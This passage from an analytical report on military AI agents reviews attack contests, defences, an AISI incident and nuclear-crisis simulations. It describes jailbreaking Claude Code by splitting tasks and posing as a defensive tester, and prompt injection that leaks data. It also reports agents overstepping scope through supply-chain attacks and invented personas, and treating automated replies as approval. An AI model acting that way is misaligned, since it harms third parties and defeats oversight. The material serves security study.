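Claims in research papers need the most care. Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a DeepSeek-based system that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional team of planners 48 hours. The human team would then have about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to plan a battle. The comparison is therefore worthless as a measure of planning, though the system may well be fast.

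Cheung and Lau's account of what Chinese military experts think of DeepSeek's models has a similar problem. The experts reportedly consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and prefer the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full versions are the same size. Whoever made the mistake, it is a reason not to rely on the technical details in this literature.

The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power can draw on secret intelligence as well as public notices. The latest edition, from December 2025, mostly describes events in 2024. Officials wrote that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones, and that China had continued to invest in AI for "decision-making assistance", according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). They also listed answering military decision-makers'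 questions as a use for language models, though this would be true for any army. They were cautious about actual use, judging that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI runs through the whole force, as California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* reports.

The evidence of use is thin and mostly concerns other kinds of work. A senior engineer at the institute that designs some of China's fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau write that some military pilot projects are under way but call adoption "nascent". Public records don't identify any Chinese headquarters that plans with an agent every day.

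### What Chinese military authors worry about

Chinese officers and researchers have written at length about why AI might fail them. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. These writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many feared that the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding the technology. American leaders have been hearing the opposite. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, says that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China because of regulation and bureaucracy, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*.

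The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has few records of real combat to train models on. CSET found in 2021 that this inexperience had made it hard for the PLA to obtain some of the data it needed, such as the radar signatures that weapons use to recognise targets. Chinese defence contractors also acknowledged that deep-learning systems need a lot of data, lack common sense and can't easily explain their results.

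DeepSeek has not settled these doubts. Cheung and Lau found Chinese authors reporting that one model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, including assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. The tests used samples too small for firm conclusions. Some analysts feared that an enemy could manipulate open-source models or that data would leak from them. Others feared that commanders would lose control over lethal decisions if they couldn't see how a model reached its recommendation.

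The Western cyber agencies have nearly the same worries about agents, which weakens the idea that a careful American force would face a Chinese one unconcerned about security. But the PLA could adopt agents quickly despite published doubts. Some of the people who raised these doubts still wanted it to use DeepSeek widely, with stronger checks on who could access a model and whether anyone had altered it. Outsiders also cannot tell how much journal articles influence generals. American officers publish warnings about AI too, and the Pentagon has sped up its adoption anyway.

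### Russia

Much less public information is available about Russian decision support. The defence ministry opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow in 2014 to combine data from across the armed forces for senior commanders, and it set up a department for AI in 2022. Neither step shows that Russian staffs plan with language models, let alone agents. Most published work on Russian military AI is about drones, and nobody appears to have counted Russia's purchases as CSET has counted China's.

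The public evidence of Russian hackers' use of AI is clearer. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency response team described a malicious program called LAMEHUG. It linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. On a victim's computer, LAMEHUG sent a request over the internet to a Qwen model and ran the commands the model returned. The program was not an agent, because it didn't send the results back to the model so that the model could choose the next step.

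### GTG-1002

The most detailed public account of a rival state using an agent comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025 it reported detecting a spying campaign that September by a group it called GTG-1002, which it said with "high confidence" was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them.

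The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scanning a network to attacking it. The agent also made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

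Security researchers objected that nobody else could verify the story. Kevin Beaumont, a well-known British researcher, noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (the internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder). Critics also said that the tools were ordinary ones which existing defences could detect. They asked how Anthropic had measured the 80 to 90%, and whether the evidence pointed to the Chinese government. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a story that made its model look powerful and its security team alert. But the company also reported that spies had misused its product for weeks, which it seems unlikely to have invented.

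The dispute is about the evidence for one campaign, and agents could be capable attackers whoever was behind it. If Anthropic's account is right, it supports Pugh's narrow argument about cyber defence far better than Hegseth's broad one, because the hackers used an agent in the kind of operation where speed matters most. It also complicates the idea of a race between two countries' technologies. The hackers used an American model, which Anthropic could monitor and cut off, and an American headquarters would not have stopped them by deploying its own planning agent sooner.

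PLA documents contain a possible parallel. McFaul and Bresnick report that in March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. If the unit ran the model on its own computers, no foreign company could see how it was used.

### How secrecy and interests distort the estimates

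Secrecy mostly leads to undercounts of Chinese projects. CSET's researchers think the PLA's most important command systems are probably classified. If so, its public notices leave out the projects that matter most for decision support. McFaul and colleagues add that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to others that the PLA awards by invitation.

But secrecy also forces analysts to rely on assumptions, which can push estimates up. CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Multiplying the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion by 1.9%, the share of public contracts that involved AI, gives that figure. This calculation assumes that secret purchases have the same mix as public ones and that AI contracts are as large as the average contract. The awards with known values in 2023 and 2024 come to about $268 million a year,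 a sixth of the estimate. CSET regarded $1.6 billion as a minimum because the costliest projects are likely to be secret, which may be right but can't be confirmed from the public notices.

Several groups benefit if people believe a high estimate. Sankar's company sells the kind of software that a worried Pentagon would buy, and officials who want larger budgets or fewer rules can cite the same threat. McFaul and Bresnick argued for limits on chip exports to China when they published their examples in April 2026, as a congressional committee prepared to discuss such limits. They concluded that the speed of the PLA's work on military AI, including deployment, was hardly in question, although they had conceded that their data didn't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said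 that the PLA doesn't need American chips and couldn't rely on them.

In a March 2026 article for Foreign Affairs, three CSET researchers argued that the United States was still ahead of China in computing power and operational experience, according to The Decoder. They blamed slow purchasing and the government's conflicts with AI companies for weakening that lead.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. CSET put the raw contract data from its 2020 study online, but the 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 are no longer accessible online. Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, but invite readers with questions about the sources to contact them.

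## Security tests: how agents leak data and exceed their instructions

Tests of the models inside agents can show, at least in part, whether an agent is safe to use, which procurement notices can't. Civilian researchers can run these tests because the Pentagon wants to field the same models that companies release to the public. The tests took place in simulations or on civilian systems, so a headquarters can learn the most from them if its own agent has similar tools and instructions.

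### Three ways to spill a secret

In the earlier example of prompt injection, a sentence hidden in a supplier's repair bulletin makes the planning staff's agent attach its readiness list to a parts order. Developers train models to give the user's request more weight than a sentence in a document, but this is only a tendency that a cleverly written sentence can overcome. The scaffolding then sends the list because the agent has permission to order parts. If an officer asked for repair times, the agent still gives the correct ones, so nothing looks wrong.

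This attack works only if the agent reads text that an enemy can influence, holds secret information and can send messages out. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent the leak, but the staff wanted the agent for a job that needs all three.

An agent has excessive privileges when it can reach more than its task requires. If the staff save time by letting the agent use an officer's login, anyone who takes control of the agent can open whatever the officer can, including intelligence reports that have nothing to do with trucks. Excessive privileges can also cause a spill without an enemy, because an agent with wider access than the officer questioning it may answer from files that the officer has no right to see.

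In July 2025, a US government team showed that an attacker could hijack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and websites on a user's behalf. The team, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with a hijacking of the agent itself, and the whole attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

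Aggregation, which produced the list of the brigade's weak points, can happen without an attack or an incorrect permission. According to MeriTalk, Garrett Lee, the Broadcom executive who described that case, concluded that organisations must consider both the data an AI system receives and how sensitive its inferences could be.

It is hard to review combinations of databases in advance. Four databases can be combined in 11 ways, counting every set of two or more, and a security officer could review them all in an afternoon. Twenty databases allow more than a million combinations. The alternative is to classify each answer as the agent produces it. A simple rule would give every answer the highest grade of any file behind it, but this fails when several unclassified files add up to a secret. A human reviewer could catch some of those cases, but the review would take up much of the time the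 agent saved. Attack competitions don't measure this problem, because they count the times an agent breaks a rule, and an agent that aggregates files this way breaks none.

### What attackers achieved

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest public competition of this kind, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers, led by the security company Gray Swan, put the agents into 44 simulated settings with rules to follow. One agent, for example, had access to medical records but was not allowed to reveal them to other patients. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes ruled on appeals.

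Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly at every type of task. Attacks typed directly into the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, while attacks hidden in data the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%. This difference matters for the planning staff because an enemy can rarely type into a headquarters' agent but may well be able to write something it reads.

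Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attack made a model break the rules in 20 to 60% of the settings, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough in nearly all settings for most models. These attacks had already worked somewhere, so someone starting from nothing would need many more tries. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

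Gray Swan's next contest of this type was harder because, for an attack to succeed, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and usually also give the user an answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

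The two contests used different tasks and scoring, so the large drop from 27.1% to these rates doesn't measure progress. Attackers in the second contest also had advantages that a foreign intelligence service would lack, because they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But they had only one turn, whereas a real attacker could build up a deception over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

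All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them. Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Results for newer models are also available from AgentDojo, a standard test of office work in four simulated settings: a workplace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that AgentDojo hides instructions in what the agent's tools return, then automatically checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's.

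Newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks fairly well. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of them succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without any added defence. In *CT0* (2026), none of 64 succeeded against Alias3-max. But both tests used fixed attacks, which defenders can study in advance. An intelligence service would write new ones, as the AutoDojo system does for each target.

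The risk also depends on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. AutoDojo attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, while it did banking tasks. The attack succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had fully specified the task and 66.7% when the user had left the agent to choose the action. A staff would want an agent for open-ended orders such as "Clear up the shortages in this plan", which leave much more room for an injected instruction to influence the agent's actions than "Pay this bill" does.

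### Many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first two rows of this table use the highest and lowest rates from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. The last row assumes a model ten times as resistant as the most resistant model in that contest.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
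|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that reads supplier bulletins, news and intercepted messages may take in thousands of outside texts a day. An enemy who places an instruction in just a few of them each week would reach 139 attempts within a year.

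The contest's results show that the formula exaggerates, though. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times in 37 scenarios, or about 324 times per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 80% of the scenarios. They actually broke it in 13, or 35%. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains part of the gap, but some tasks also seem to have been much harder to subvert than others. An attacker may subvert a weak task quickly but fail a thousand times on a well-protected one. A headquarters would need to know which of its agent's tasks are weak, and it can't learn this from an average rate.

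An attacker can also buy access to a commercial model, rehearse against it in private and send the target only the text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks also carried over between companies' products. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on every other model, and one template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Buying agents from several suppliers therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Rehearsal is harder against a military agent whose tools and instructions are secret, which is a good reason to keep them secret, but an insider or an earlier leak could reveal them.

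### Agents that trust other agents

A headquarters could limit the damage by replacing its single agent with several, each holding only part of the data. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) suggest this for Brazil's armed forces in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*. In their design, a coordinating agent splits an officer's request among specialist agents, and a human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. An agent doing administrative work could search logistics and finance records freely, while one at the tactical level could only raise alerts and make suggestions.

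If the planning staff adopted this design, the agent that reads repair bulletins would never see the deployment files. But agents have to pass results to one another, and each message could carry a hidden instruction. The supply agent might copy a poisoned sentence from the bulletin into its summary, and the movement agent would then trust it because it came from another agent. Braga and colleagues want every agent to verify who sent a message, which would stop an impostor but wouldn't stop the genuine supply agent from passing on text it should have ignored. The coordinating agent also still has to merge the results, so it can compile the list of weak points just as the single agent did.

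Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on communication between agents succeeded up to 100% of the time. The systems tested lacked adequate safeguards, so the figure is little evidence of how a carefully designed system would perform. Nobody has yet built or attacked the architecture they propose. They suggest testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measuring, among other things, how often injections succeed and how long officers take to approve its recommendations.

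### What a defence costs

The simplest defences change only the agent's prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after each document or by marking outside text as untrusted. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo's, such defences left agents nearly as useful as before but stopped few attacks.

Filters, which scan what an agent reads for hidden instructions, stop more attacks but also block harmless text. A filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4% when there was no attack. AutoDojo's fresh attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had with no filter. *CT0* reports a similar tradeoff for a guard that inspects both what the agent has read and what it is about to do. Successful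 attacks fell from 16 of 64 to 4, and completed tasks fell from 23 of 32 to 13.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, under attack. The agent completed 60.9% of its tasks without a defense and 32.0% with a detector. Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the agent had to pay a bill that the injected text had overwritten, so no agent could have paid it.

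A third approach redesigns the agent so that outside text can't control its actions. In CaMeL, a design from 2025, one model writes the whole plan from the user's request before any outside text arrives. A second model reads the outside text but can't call tools. A sentence in a repair bulletin could still falsify a repair time, but it couldn't add a step that emails the readiness list.

The weakness of this approach is that an agent can't always know its steps in advance. The planning staff's agent looked for spare parts only because it had discovered 29 broken trucks. DRIFT, a related design, also starts with a plan but can revise it under supervision. *AgentDyn* found that DRIFT kept more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL did but lost a significant part of it on open-ended tasks. Another design, Progent, adjusts the agent's permissions while the agent works, and did well on AgentDojo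 in both security and usefulness.

These drawbacks change the earlier calculation about delay, which assumed that hardening cut the chance of compromise from 12% to 2% with little or no loss of usefulness. If hardening instead reduces the agent's benefit, g, by 39%, as PIGuard reduced completed tasks, the result depends on the size of g. With g at 0.05, the hardened agent is worth 0.024 and the unhardened one 0.008, and the longest worthwhile delay drops from 81% of the period to 66%. With g at 0.10, as it might be when rivals have agents, the hardened agent is worth 0.054 and the unhardened one 0.052. The staff should then wait for hardening only if it takes less than about 3% of the period, or eleven days of a year.

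This is the strongest support the test results give to Hegseth's case for speed. But it depends on a crude filter, and a headquarters could choose a better defence or limit the agent to tasks where the filter rarely interferes. It also uses office tasks as a stand-in for military ones, and the chances of compromise are still guesses.

### What isolation costs

An agent on a network with no outside connection can't email stolen data to an enemy, which is the most direct way to leak it. But staff still have to carry in repair bulletins and foreign reports, and these can contain injected instructions. An agent that follows them could spoil a plan or save a secret where other people on the network can read it.

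An isolated agent can use only the models that its owner can install. Braga and colleagues suggest open models such as Llama or Mistral, which Brazil could run on its own computers. These models may be easier to subvert. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against every model in their study, and 53% worked against Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL, compared with 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the open models, since most of the attacks came from people who had been targeting weaker models, but open models also did worse than Claude and GPT in the contest itself. A rich customer can avoid part of this problem by having a supplier install its best closed model on a classified service.

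The agent also loses tools. It can't check the weather, the queue at the port or a supplier's stock until someone brings the data across, and by then the data may be out of date. In the earlier example, an old file put friendly troops under artillery fire. Updates arrive more slowly too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in December 2026 Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to deal with weaknesses in their connected systems "within hours, not days". Staff who carry every update in by hand will struggle to do that. According to the same article, he also advised removing internet access from systems that don't need it, so he evidently thinks isolation is often worth the trouble.

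### Actions that nobody requested

An agent can also exceed its instructions without an enemy's help. In one case, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats as specification gaming, an AI assistant removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list to get its user a place. The best-documented examples come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

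On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

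In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the target uses instead of attacking the target directly. The agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm and shut down the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

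AISI had created some of the conditions for this. It had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers, which are filters that developers use to block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. The prompt said which networks the agents could attack, but nobody had told them how they could and couldn't use the internet, as OpenAI points out in its account. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that with open internet access and no classifiers, the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising".

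He may be right, but AISI had judged the same risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved. A headquarters could make the same mistake if it installs a new model every few months and leaves the old permissions in place.

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was a fluke. Each gave an agent a difficult hacking task, a record of failed attempts and apparent internet access, but another model generated all the replies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It also examines the models' written reasoning in the runs where they did not try this.

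| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
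| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because a model that stops only at practical obstacles might go further if the attack were easier. Even the good results for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had become safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's results may instead overstate the risk, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with real ones.

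Clear instructions greatly reduced attacks but didn't eliminate them. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) retested the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often misbehaved. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In a replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues put a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" into the summary that Mythos 5 used as its memory of earlier work. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would usually put such an order in the main instructions, where it might be more effective.

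In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission before a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on human approval, because a tired officer who keeps clicking "continue" gives an agent much the same answer as AISI's script did, and the log will still record that a human agreed.

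OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. At Astra's launch, the company said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may respect the limits of one exercise and not another. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in July AISI had found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions in its cyber exercises, and that Sol attempted them in 12.6% of tests. The rates depend so much on the situation that none of them can predict how often an agent would exceed its instructions in a headquarters.

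Unlike AISI's agent, a planning agent isn't told to hack anything, and on a classified network it couldn't reach a public software project. It might also have its supplier's usual safeguards, which AISI says would be designed to block such attacks (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence that their findings extend beyond hacking exercises. Still, AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, and a staff sets such a task when it tells its agent to clear up shortages of parts that don't exist. The agent that took an air-defence battalion's reserved parts could have done so for a similar reason.

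Least privilege is supposed to contain such an agent, but it works only if the agent can't break into systems it has no permission to use. AISI tested that ability in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong protections and no deliberate way in. The attacks were authorised, since AISI was testing skill and had asked the models to gain administrator control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

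AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards, along with an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and ran entirely on its owner's premises, which is unusual for a company but may be less so for a military headquarters. It had no old equipment or real users, and most armed forces have plenty of both. Nobody was watching it for intruders. Haigh said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, which would have had most of a day to notice the intrusion in a typical run.

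## Experiments on decisions: simulated crises, human subjects and staff trials

An agent that leaks nothing and stays within its permissions can still give bad advice. Researchers have studied this by putting language models in charge of fictional countries, by giving people right and wrong advice and counting how many followed it, and by timing officers and software on similar planning problems. Commanders want to know whether their officers make better decisions with an agent than without one, and each type of experiment provides only part of the answer.

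### Models in charge of countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones. Violent and nuclear actions were rare but occurred with most of the models.

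Companies have long since replaced those models. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and, without access to the other's choice, chose an action that could differ from what it had announced.

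The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder. Payne gave each action a value for his own analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the starting line was 0 and all-out conventional war was 100. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres was 1,000.

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games, and 850, a threat against major cities, in 76%. The percentages in the table cover 14 appearances by each model, because a game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances. The wins exclude those games.

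| Model | Reached 450 | Reached 850 | Reached 1,000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's threshold covers every action with a value of 450 or more, and the ladder places two threats, at 850 and 950, above the first nuclear strikes. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would therefore seem to count as having used tactical weapons without firing any.

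All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and a rule that simulated accidents caused the other two cases. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. In the two accidental cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2 described its campaign of tactical strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Its written reasoning sounded like a careful staff officer's, so anyone judging the advice by its tone would have missed how extreme it was.

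No model chose one of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession would usually have given the opponent territory. The models didn't see this formula, but they saw who gained territory after every turn and could learn from it.

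The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the model read that its allies would reconsider their commitments if it backed down. In another, it read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". A model that escalates in these scenarios may just be following the prompt.

Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. It reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne thinks the prospect of certain defeat can override a model's training in restraint. But a deadline also removed the main reason for restraint, because the game ended on that turn and the opponent could not retaliate. Two games ended with a winning nuclear strike on the last turn. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, and Payne concedes that he can't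 fully separate the two effects.

The rules didn't force escalation, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude Sonnet 4 played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4. The models evidently differ, but 21 games are too few to say by how much, as Payne acknowledges.

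### From head of state to adviser

Payne's results can't show how often the planning staff's agent would recommend a nuclear strike. A model that plays a president is trying to win a game and picks one action, which takes effect at once, while the staff's agent offers several courses of action to people who can reject them all. The results are also little evidence of whether the agent would mislead its own staff. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict and often went further than it had announced at high ones, but it was deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing.

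*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for recommendations instead. The study comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge contract. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model recommends no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The other scenarios concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and deciding whether to build a bomb. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

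In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up as much as 22% of answers from GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE, also Chinese, to 23% for GLM.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a change of model doesn't explain the contrast with its record in Payne's games. Part of the difference comes from counting turns in one study and games in the other. A player that used nuclear weapons on 2% of its turns would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. That is still far short of every game, so the scoring, the deadlines or the role must also matter.

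Wording affected advice less than it seemed to in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some crisis prompts, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

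Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the states' nuclear doctrines, which the models often mentioned, rather than bias. Of the answers that the researchers read closely with China as the acting state, a quarter mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a planning staff that asks an agent to play the enemy in a wargame would need to know whether the agent is reproducing a doctrine or a stereotype, and they can't learn that from the benchmark.

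For everyday staff work, the most important result may be that the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times in just 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who put the same question to the same agent could get opposite advice without knowing it. Staff can easily detect this by asking several times, but consistent advice isn't necessarily sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

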